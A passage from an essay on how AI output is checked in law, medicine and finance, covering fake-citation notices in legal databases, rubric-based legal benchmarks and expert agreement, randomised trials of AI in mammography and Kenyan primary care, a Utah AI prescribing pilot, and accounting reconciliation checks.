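Lexis and Westlaw now put a notice on opinions that discuss suspect citations, and try not to link those citations. They have sometimes failed, and linked an invented case to the real case with the same citation. In early June 2026, the notice was on 889 cases in Lexis and 797 in Westlaw. Lexis also plans to label each suspect citation by type, such as an invented case or a false quotation from a real one. That would help automated checkers, which now have to recognise the notice by its wording. Westlaw changed its wording in the spring of 2026, and a librarian's automatic search for these cases stopped working.

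The precautions seem to have kept other courts from relying on *Varghese*. Only one other court has cited it, as a warning in a decision that disciplined a lawyer. But UNC Law Library records that at least one judge has also cited false authority, and an opinion that relied on an invented case would carry no notice until a court discovered the problem.

A court opinion that mistakenly cites an invented case could mislead the better detectors in particular. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the GPT-5 detector could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* in CourtListener. It searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case under the same Westlaw number, and correctly classified the case as real. The same method would confirm an invented case once a single court had cited it.

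## Whether experts agree on a complete and correct answer

A brief can pass every citation check and still reach the wrong conclusion or leave out the point that decides the case. To score those mistakes, a tester needs a complete and correct answer to compare the brief against, and in law that usually means asking experts what the answer should contain. If competent lawyers would disagree about that, a score based on any one lawyer's answer means little.

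### How Legal Research Bench scores an answer

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, run by Vals AI, of 413 open-ended questions about American law. Fifteen practising attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the questions, spending about four hours on each. Each question comes with a reference answer, a list of sources and a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria. The rubrics average 9.4 criteria and include only points that a correct answer must contain. The attorneys weighted each criterion from 1 to 3, with 3 for the central legal conclusion.

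One published question concerns a Virginia haulage company that chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer and had a finance company buy them and lease them to it. The cooling failed after four months, and then the manufacturer went bankrupt. The haulage company has stopped paying the finance company and asks whether it can lawfully do so, and whether the finance company is responsible for the trailers. The answer to both questions is essentially no, because Virginia law makes the promise to pay in this type of business lease irrevocable once the customer accepts the goods.

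The rubric for this question has 12 criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight genuine authorities but missed one criterion, while Kimi K2.6 met all 12 but cited nothing. Both failed, because an answer must meet every criterion and also pass a check on its sources. The main score, the all-pass rate, is the share of questions on which an answer does both. The models could search the web and CourtListener for up to three hours per question. When the law might change, the question states the date as of which the model should answer.

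### How far the lawyers agreed

A language model, GPT-5.4, did the scoring. To check whether its scores were reliable, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys score 341 rubric items from 45 answers. The attorneys agreed on 83.4% of the items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.644.

Kappa corrects for agreement by luck. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement that luck alone would produce, then

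κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Kappa measures agreement on a scale from 0, no better than chance, to 1, perfect agreement. In this study, the majority of attorneys passed 67.7% of the items. Two people who each passed that share at random would agree on 0.677² + 0.323², or about 56%, of the items. The observed agreement was 83.4%, so kappa is (0.834 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or about 0.62. The published figure is slightly higher, probably because the attorneys did not all pass the same share.

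The paper describes the 83.4% once as agreement between pairs of attorneys and once as agreement with the majority. All three attorneys gave the same verdict on about 75% of the items if the figure refers to pairs, but on only about half if it refers to the majority. The ambiguity also affects the paper's claim that GPT-5.4, which matched the majority on 87.4% of items, did better than the human baseline. On the pairwise reading, the average attorney matched the majority about 92% of the time, which is above GPT-5.4's rate, though counting each attorney's own vote towards the majority raises the attorneys' figure.

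Either way, the figure comes from favourable conditions. Drozdov and colleagues kept a question only if its answer was objective enough for attorneys to agree on, which rules out questions like Hart's toy car in the park. The three attorneys also applied an existing rubric, so their agreement shows that lawyers can usually tell whether an answer makes a given point, but not that they would have chosen the same points.

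### What the models got wrong

The best of the 13 models in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available rubric weight but fully passed only 42.9% of the questions. Scores have since risen. On the leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), dated 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 55.77%, three models tie for second with 55.29%, and Claude Opus 4.8 has 43.75%. These scores are all multiples of 1/208, so they seem to come from the 208 questions that Vals AI reserves for testing, and the leader is ahead by one question.

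The failures were often serious. Across the 13 models in the paper, 29.5% of answers missed at least one highest-weight criterion. Another 4.3% met every criterion but failed the source check. The remaining failures, about 39% of answers, missed only lower-weight criteria, but even those criteria often required a particular statute or controlling authority.

The results partly support the view that law is hard to verify because authorities conflict and change. On questions that required a model to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the rules of different states, the all-pass rate was 20.4%, compared with 29.9% on the rest. Every model showed this gap. After Drozdov and colleagues controlled for rubric length, number of sources and area of law, the odds of passing were still about a third lower. But questions about whether a rule was still good law, or how it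 had developed, had a pass rate of 28.7%, slightly above the overall 27.2%. Changes in the law seem to cause little extra difficulty when a question states its date and the model can search.

The area of law made more difference than either. Models fully passed 44.2% of questions on health law but only 14.9% of those on family law. An average across all of law would hide this 29-point gap, which fits the view that the task matters more than the field.

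### Why 85% of the points is not 85% of the answers

Suppose a rubric has nine criteria and a model has an 85% chance of meeting each. If the failures are independent, the chance of meeting all nine is

0.85⁹ ≈ 0.23.

Claude Opus 4.8 fully passed 42.9% of questions, nearly twice as many as would be expected if it missed each criterion independently. This suggests that its failures cluster. Some answers miss several criteria, which leaves more answers complete. The average failed answer lost about a quarter of the rubric's weight (14.6 percentage points of missing weight spread over the 57.1% of answers that failed), which is closer to two missed criteria than one in a rubric of nine.

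Clustering may not explain the whole difference. The 85.4% is a share of the criteria's total weight, so if the model did worse on the heavier criteria, it met more than 85.4% of all the criteria. If failures were independent, it would have to meet 91% of the criteria to reach an all-pass rate of 42.9%.

Rubrics also vary in length, from one criterion to 31. In a hypothetical test where half the rubrics have four criteria and half have 14, the average is still nine. A model with an 85% chance of meeting each criterion would complete 52% of the short rubrics and 10% of the long ones, or 31% overall, even if its failures did not cluster. Length had a clear effect in the real test, where the 13 models passed 41.8% of questions with six criteria or fewer and 15.2% of those with 13 or more.

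### Harvey's benchmark and the cost of one false statement

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, has published a benchmark with much longer rubrics. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks modelled on work that a partner gives to a junior lawyer. Each task consists of a short instruction and a folder of documents. In one, a fictional software company is about to be sold for $458 million, and the agent must report which of its contracts contain terms that a change of ownership would trigger. The rubric for this task has 57 criteria covering nine issues planted in the documents. Each issue has four to nine criteria, which cover points such as the underlying facts, the seriousness of the problem, the money at stake and what to do about it.

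Artificial Analysis runs its own version on 120 private tasks. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the rubrics have between 44 and 90 criteria, with a median of 55, and three language models judge each one. Since version 1.1, other judges have also checked for material hallucinations, which are statements that contradict the documents or have no basis in them, and that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero.

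Vals AI also runs Harvey's private tasks, but without this rule. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* and Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), and uses the highest setting that Artificial Analysis lists for each model.

| Model | Criteria met (%) | Material hallucinations per task | All-pass rate with the hallucination rule, Artificial Analysis (%) | All-pass rate without it, Vals AI (%) |
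|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4 | 0.03 | 20.8 | not listed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8 | 0.06 | 15.0 | 16.3 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5 | 0.62 | 13.1 | 23.3 |
| Muse Wonder | 95.1 | 0.89 | 10.0 | 23.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.8 | 0.74 | 9.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen4 Max | 91.2 | 0.36 | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0 | 1.68 | 8.9 | not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0 | 0.75 | 7.2 | 5.0 |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than any other model in the table but fully passed only 8.9% of tasks, probably because it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. The last column supports this explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely hallucinated, did about equally well on both boards, while four models that hallucinated more often scored 9 to 14 points lower on the board where the rule applied. Claude Fable 5.2 does not fit this pattern. Vals AI warns that the two boards are not comparable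 because their software and judges also differ, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Failures cluster here too, and the evidence is better than in Legal Research Bench because the first column is simply the share of criteria passed. A system with a 94.4% chance of passing each of 55 independent criteria would fully pass about 4% of tasks, or about 8% if every rubric had the minimum of 44 criteria. Astra for Law 6.2 fully passed 20.8%, after the deduction for hallucinations. The design of the rubrics probably explains much of this difference, since an agent that overlooks one contract clause can fail every criterion about it. If each task had nine independent issues, and a system passed or failed all the criteria for an issue together, the same calculation would give about 60%, which is above the actual result.

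### Lawyers without a checklist

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *JudgmentBench* whether a rubric captures what lawyers value in an answer. They took 30 tasks from an earlier Harvey benchmark and had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth, precision and completeness. Then 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience assessed the answers. On some tasks a lawyer scored each answer against an expert rubric, and on others the lawyer chose the better of two.

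When lawyers chose between two answers, they picked the one of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. When they scored answers with a rubric, the scores put such pairs in the right order only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, while chance would give 50%. Yang and colleagues also pooled the judgments on each task and measured how closely the resulting order matched the intended one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Direct choices averaged 0.908 and rubric scores 0.150. About three-quarters of the comparisons between answers of different quality on a single criterion were ties. Using the rubric also took more than twice as long as choosing directly.

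Individual lawyers still disagreed a lot. A lawyer's preference matched the majority preference among the others 66.2% of the time. This figure somewhat understates their agreement, because they generally saw different versions of the answers.

The study is weaker evidence against rubrics than it looks from these numbers, partly because the better answers were also longer. The researchers ran a follow-up that reversed which answer was longer, then estimated that about two-thirds of the advantage over chance was associated with length. The intended order is also only what the researchers asked a model to produce, and an "excellent" answer may add depth that the client doesn't need and that a rubric could rightly ignore. Still, the result is a warning that a rubric total can be a poor guide to which of two answers is better.

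A reference answer may not be the best answer either. Thomson Reuters (2026) reports that attorneys preferred the output of its product CoCounsel Legal to the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 complex tasks. Thomson Reuters was testing its own product, so the figure may be too high. If it is even roughly right, a rubric derived from one expert's answer will sometimes penalise a better answer.

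### Doctors and finance experts

A comparison of expert agreement in law and other fields should ideally use the same measure in each. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with 500 legal and 600 financial tasks built by the same procedure. The data company Scale AI recruited 182 professionals, who wrote questions from their own work and 10 to 30 weighted criteria for each. Some criteria subtract points, for example for discussing an irrelevant tax provision. An independent expert then reviewed the criteria and agreed that 93.9% were valid. When two experts used the criteria to grade answers on 101 tasks, their agreement (kappa) was 0.589.

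The 93.9% doesn't show that a second expert would have written a similar list of criteria, because approving someone else's sensible criterion is easier than thinking of it. The kappa measures agreement on whether an answer meets the criteria, as in Legal Research Bench.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the medical counterpart, and *PRBench* borrowed much of its method. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench as a set of 5,000 health conversations, developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries, with rubrics that physicians wrote. One version keeps only criteria that several physicians endorsed. Like the selection of questions in Legal Research Bench, this makes the scoring more dependable but removes some of the disagreement that a comparison of fields would need to measure.

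The table lists the available figures on agreement, including those from *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark that compared a model judge with three legal experts.

| Study | Field | Who agreed with whom | About what | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drozdov and colleagues | Law | Attorneys with one another | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 83.4% | 0.644 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Law and finance | One expert with another | Whether an answer meets a criterion | | 0.589 |
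| *LexRubric* | Law | A model with three experts | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 79.4% | 0.589 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Law and finance | A reviewer with the rubric | Whether a criterion is valid | 93.9% | |
| Yang and colleagues | Law | A lawyer with most of the others | Which quality level is better | 66.2% | |

These figures don't show in which field experts agree most. The kappa from *PRBench* combines law and finance, and the one from *LexRubric* doesn't compare experts with each other. Kappa also depends on how good the answers are. If two graders again agreed on 83.4% of criteria, but each passed 90% of them because the answers were better, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa would fall from about 0.6 to 0.08. A field could therefore appear to have less expert agreement only because the models tested in it were better.

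The model scores in *PRBench* also don't show whether experts agree as often in law as in finance. In November 2025 the best scores were nearly equal, at 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, but different people wrote the two sets of rubrics, and they could have made either set harder by adding demanding criteria.

Ranking the three fields fairly would require several experts in each field to answer the same randomly chosen questions without seeing one another's work. Researchers could then count how often the experts reached the same conclusion and named the same essential points. This would measure only agreement, and experts who agree can still be wrong. In medicine and finance, researchers can sometimes also check answers against what later happens to a patient or a price.

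### Whether all-pass scoring is too strict

Grupen and colleagues defend all-pass scoring by saying that a report finding eight of ten risks in a deal "is not 80% useful", because either missing risk could change the price. Vals AI adds that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, since it may read as sound. These are good arguments about errors of omission, which are a real problem, given the 29.5% of answers that missed a central point. The tenant facing eviction in the earlier example could lose their home because of one missing point, and would have no way of noticing that it was missing.

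The arguments depend on every criterion being essential, which is more plausible for Legal Research Bench than for Harvey's benchmark. The attorneys who wrote Legal Research Bench judged each criterion necessary. Harvey's criteria include severity ratings, on which lawyers may reasonably differ, and formatting choices. A lawyer who will review the report anyway can fix the formatting in a minute, so a measure of how much work remains is more useful to that lawyer. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of tasks on which a system misses no more than one or two criteria, which is closer to such a measure.

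Long rubrics also magnify mistakes in the test. If a judge wrongly fails a random 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a task with 55 criteria has a 58% chance of passing. Faulty criteria have a similar effect. Vals AI reports that Harvey had to remove 17 impossible criteria from its 120 private tasks. That is roughly one criterion in 400, but if each was in a different task, 14% of the tasks would have been impossible to pass. The problem seems smaller in Legal Research Bench, which has shorter rubrics. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of attorneys on whether the whole answer passed in 39 of 45 cases.

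Another drawback is that all-pass scores give little information about weaker systems. When Artificial Analysis launched the first version of its test in July 2026, 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks (*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026). Most models passed a majority of the criteria, but the all-pass rate could not distinguish between those 13 because they all scored zero.

In one respect all-pass scoring is too lenient, because a rubric covers only what its author thought to include. Every criterion in Legal Research Bench awards points for something an answer should contain, so a false statement that no criterion covers loses no points unless it comes with a bad link. This favours long answers, which have more chances to include the required points. The reference answers average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. In Harvey's benchmark, Artificial Analysis tries to catch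 such false statements with its hallucination check, but the check compares the work only with the documents in the folder and does not examine citations to statutes or case law. An agent could therefore rely on an overruled case in its report and still receive full marks, as long as no criterion mentioned that case.

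## Verification in medicine

Doctors who disagree about an answer can often examine the patient again, whereas lawyers usually have to consult more documents or more lawyers. A biopsy can show whether a lump is cancer, a blood test can show whether a drug has lowered someone's cholesterol, and in time doctors can see which patients survived. These are outcome checks, which test an output against what later happens in the world, and their results don't depend on how well anyone has argued.

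An outcome check can show that experts are wrong even when they agree. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors, because those who had them were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in 1991 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial reported that 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. A rubric written by heart specialists in 1985 might well have awarded points for prescribing these drugs.

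The trial could show this because patients were assigned the drugs at random. This makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the treatment, so the treatment is the likely cause of any difference too large to be luck. Researchers can test an AI tool the same way without having to agree on the ideal answer for each patient. Exam benchmarks such as MedQA lack this advantage because they score answers against a key that somebody wrote.

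### The limits of outcome checks

Some outcomes take years to appear, and by then the developer may have replaced the AI system. Doctors also never see what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment. Most sore throats get better whatever the doctor prescribes, so a recovery is weak evidence that the prescription worked. A randomised trial can show whether a treatment works on average across a group, but not whether it helped a particular patient.

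Medical records are also incomplete. Hospitals can lose track of patients who move away, go to a different hospital or don't answer the phone. A doctor may notice that a child looks seriously ill but write down only the temperature. Doctors leave much of their judgment out of the record, whereas courts normally have to give reasons for their decisions, as the Indian bail case showed.

Even a biopsy needs a pathologist to interpret it, and pathologists sometimes disagree. Doctors also biopsy only people they already suspect of having a disease, so if a scan looks clear, there is normally no biopsy to show whether the radiologist missed something.

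### Cancers that appear between screenings

Some women with a clear scan at breast screening are diagnosed with breast cancer before their next screening is due. These interval cancers help to reveal errors of omission, much as sampling the rejected documents does in technology-assisted review.

The Swedish MASAI trial used interval cancers to test AI. Gommers and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reported its main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. The AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them detect cancers.

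HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. The difference could easily be due to chance, since a rough 95% interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did. A news release carried by ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, went further, saying that AI reduces diagnoses in the following years by 12%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that this reduction was not statistically significant.

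The same paper reports that radiologists found more cancers at screening with AI, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, while their reading workload fell by 44%. These figures also give the sensitivity of screening, which is the medical term for recall. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

with AI, 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%;

without AI, 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%.

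This difference was statistically significant. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed until at least the next screening without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and sensitivity would rise even if all the extra cancers were harmless. The expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Data on later screening rounds and deaths would be better evidence.

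An interval cancer also doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. According to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, dense tissue can hide a tumour, and some tumours show only minor signs or develop between screenings. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists review the earlier scans of 429 women with interval cancer to find out which cancers had been visible. They classified each scan as a true negative, as showing minimal signs, or as a false negative. So deciding whether a particular cancer was missed again depends on expert opinion. MASAI didn't require that judgement, because unavoidable interval cancers should be about equally common in two randomly chosen groups.

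*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women in the trial, which compared how many cancers each screening method detected. To count the cancers that screening had missed, the researchers had to wait up to two years after each scan. Those results appeared almost five years after the first women joined in April 2021.

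### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

A language model that advises on every kind of complaint is harder to test, because no single later event shows what it missed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of such a system, AI Consult, at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The clinics belong to Penda Health, which carried out the study with OpenAI. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care. OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews their notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore the advice.

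Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each clinic. The paper's group sizes add up to 39,579 visits, although its headline figure is 39,849. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, from March to April 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

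These checks rely on experts' opinions of documents. The researchers could also check outcomes, because Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. Among patients who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

Physician reviews and patient outcomes give very different pictures of the same clinics. The published figures imply that the physicians saw treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, yet only about 4% of patients were no better after eight days. Recovery may not reveal these errors, because most common illnesses pass by themselves and a needless antibiotic can do harm that the patient never notices. The physicians may also have been too strict, and they agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29) on whether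 a visit contained an error.

The physicians who rated the care also saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. If two clinicians examine a child equally well but one records five findings and the other records one, the first will probably get a better rating. Some of the measured improvement may therefore be in record-keeping, especially in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%.

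The measured reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians rated the notes and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians using AI Consult had already been adjusting their notes to satisfy a language model.

Patients' behaviour was also a misleading guide to prescribing quality. Physicians judged that some patients had received inappropriate medicines. Of these, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were responding to whether they felt they had got the medicine they needed. A clinic that judged its prescribing by how many patients came back satisfied would have wrongly concluded that inappropriate prescribing was better.

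AI Consult also ran silently for the clinicians who didn't have it, which partly showed the researchers what might have happened if those clinicians had been able to see its alerts. In one case, a young adult with chest pain died, and the hidden tool had raised several red alerts. But nobody can know whether the clinician would have acted on them or whether that would have saved the patient. In three of the 12 safety reports during the study, the tool could not have helped because somebody had omitted the necessary detail or the patient had left early.

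### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of almost the same tool. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was a patient outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, and experts decided which events counted as treatment failure. Very few patients were lost to follow-up, so missing data was a much smaller problem than in the earlier study.

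Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without AI. The clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to the two groups; one had 90 in the AI group and 585 in the other. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is therefore consistent with a modest benefit but does not demonstrate one.

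Experts who read the notes were much more positive. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times as high with AI. The table shows the same pattern across the three studies.

| Study | Type of check | With AI | Without AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues | Outcome: interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No |
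| Korom and colleagues | Expert opinion of documents: visits with a treatment error | about 49% | about 57% | Yes |
| Korom and colleagues | Outcome: patients not feeling better after eight days | 3.8% | 4.3% | No |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Expert opinion of documents: appropriate treatment plan | odds 1.7 times as high | | Yes |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Outcome, confirmed by experts: treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | No |

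AI may improve notes more than it improves health, or the outcome measures may have been too crude to detect a real benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said that on any other day the child would have gone home. A child sent home with that defect might have seemed well 14 days later, in which case the trial would have recorded no treatment failure.

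More serious outcomes are easier to interpret but rarer. The trial recorded six deaths and 27 hospital admissions, too few to compare the groups properly. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows how little a few good outcomes can prove. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reported on 5 October that the state had approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that the system serves only adults, doesn't cover severe acne, and chooses from a fixed set of topical treatments. It bases its choice on facial images and structured clinical data.

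Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient receives it, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus any case involving a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

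Suppose no serious harm occurs in the first stage. If the true risk for each patient is *p*, and patients are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Seeing no serious harm in 100 patients is compatible with a risk of up to about 3%, and in 500 patients, up to about 0.6%, or one patient in 167. Few people would accept that risk of serious harm from an acne cream. The true risk is probably far lower, judging by what doctors already know about these drugs. To show by counting alone that the risk is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 patients without a serious harm.

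Even these limits are generous to the AI system. Physicians approve the first 100 prescriptions in advance, so a clean record at that stage is evidence about the system and two physicians together. The second stage tests the system's own prescribing but can include at most 500 patients. If only 200 joined, a clean record would be compatible with a risk of up to 1.5%. The calculation also assumes that every harm is discovered in time. The first stage may last only four weeks and the second only eight, so a harm that takes months to develop could appear after the system has moved to a later stage.

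The 95% target relies on expert opinion, and a sample of 100 prescriptions gives only an imprecise estimate of how often physicians agree with the system. If they agree with 95 of the 100, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If the physicians work from the same images and answers as the system, they may also miss the same problems, such as a condition that the camera doesn't capture and the patient doesn't mention.

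Press reports describe no comparison group, so the pilot can't show whether patients do better than they would have with a dermatologist or no treatment. It could still yield useful evidence on safety if many people join. The state's contract with the company, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), provides for outside auditors to receive data for statistical validation and states that it is not an endorsement.

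### What counts as an outcome in law

A law firm could apply the rule of three to its own work. If it files 100 AI-assisted briefs and no court sanctions it, the true rate of sanctions could still be as high as 3%. But the rate of serious mistakes could be much higher, because a court may not notice them.

The court's decision is the obvious candidate for a legal outcome, and it is a very good one for testing predictions. Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American judge, argued in 1897 that lawyers study the prediction of what courts will do. If an AI system predicts that a court will refuse to evict a tenant, the ruling shows whether the prediction was right, much as a biopsy tests a diagnosis.

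The ruling is much weaker evidence that the argument behind the prediction was correct. Suppose an AI system drafts a defence for the English tenant whose landlord is relying on ground 8, and wrongly treats that ground as discretionary. The judge dismisses the landlord's claim because the landlord gave only two weeks' notice when four were required. The tenant wins with a bad argument, just as a patient can recover after taking the wrong medicine. A tenant can also win because the landlord fails to turn up or can't prove the arrears, or lose despite a correct argument because the judge believes the wrong witness.

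In law, an output can also influence the outcome that is supposed to test it, a problem medicine mostly avoids. A judge may rule for a party because its brief is persuasive, whereas a tumour doesn't shrink because a radiologist has written a persuasive report. If the brief cites an invented case and the judge believes it, the mistake helps the party win. Patient satisfaction in the Nairobi clinics had a similar weakness, since patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere.

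A judgment that expressly accepts an argument is better evidence for the argument than the win alone. But the judge's written reasons are still an expert's opinion, and a higher court may reject them. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), Georgia persuaded the US Supreme Court that a state could make private sex between men a crime. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the court overruled that decision and said it had been wrong from the start. Until then, lawyers had to advise clients that *Bowers* was binding. The 1986 ruling was therefore reliable ground truth about what lower courts had to do, but a poor guide to which side had the better argument.

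Researchers can still run randomised trials in law. In a study published in 2013, James Greiner, Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy randomly offered some Massachusetts tenants facing eviction a lawyer to represent them, while the others received only limited help. About two-thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. The same design could test whether an AI system helps tenants, but not whether its legal arguments are right, because a landlord may offer a settlement just to avoid a contested hearing.

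## Verification in finance

An investor who predicts that a share will rise tomorrow can check the prediction by tomorrow evening, whereas the Swedish screening trial had to wait up to two years after each scan. But much financial work involves no prediction. Bookkeepers, auditors and many analysts establish what a company has already earned, spent or borrowed. They can test a figure by reconciling it, which means checking that it agrees with other records of the same money. A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known, and even then a good forecast can look wrong because of bad luck.

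### Accounts that have to balance

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction goes into at least two accounts. A company that pays $30,000 for a van adds $30,000 to its vehicles and takes $30,000 from its cash. If it borrows the money instead, its vehicles and its debts both rise by $30,000. After any number of correct entries,

assets = liabilities + equity,

where equity is what the owners would have left after the company paid its debts. If the two sides differ, somebody has made a mistake.

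A company's published statements also have to agree with one another. For example, net income on the income statement should match the figure that opens the cash flow statement. American listed companies file their statements with the Securities and Exchange Commission in a format called XBRL, which attaches a standard label to each figure. A program can therefore find a company's net income for 2025 without interpreting prose, but it has no such label for finding the holding of a judgment.

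*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) measured how many errors in financial statements can be found by checking accounting relationships between figures. Panda changed one figure at a time in the tagged annual statements of 43 large American companies, then ran a program that checks 15 such relationships. The program raised no false alarms but caught only 52.8% of the 1,942 errors. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 14% of those that affected comparisons between years. At the strictest setting, an error's size had little effect on whether the program caught it, because the program either checks a relationship or doesn't.

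Adding rules did not solve the problem. When the program checked 30 relationships, it caught every error but also flagged every correct set of statements. Some of the new rules compared figures that need not match, such as spending on equipment and total cash used for investment, which also includes buying other companies.

Nine of 14 language model runs flagged at least 95% of the correct statements as wrong. The prompt may partly explain this, since it listed simplified subtotals and the statements left out some of the items that make up those subtotals. The best-calibrated run raised no false alarms on the 43 correct statements. It caught all 62 errors when the altered figures kept their stray decimals, and 79% when Panda rounded them like the other figures.

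Accounts can also balance and still be false. If a bookkeeper never records an invoice, it is missing from both sides of the equation, so this check misses omissions just as a citation check does. Accounts that include invented money can balance too. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of cash in its accounts probably did not exist, after two banks in the Philippines disowned the documents that supposedly proved it did. An auditor has to look outside the books to catch invented cash, much as a lawyer has to look outside the brief to catch an invented case.

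### How well AI does the accounts

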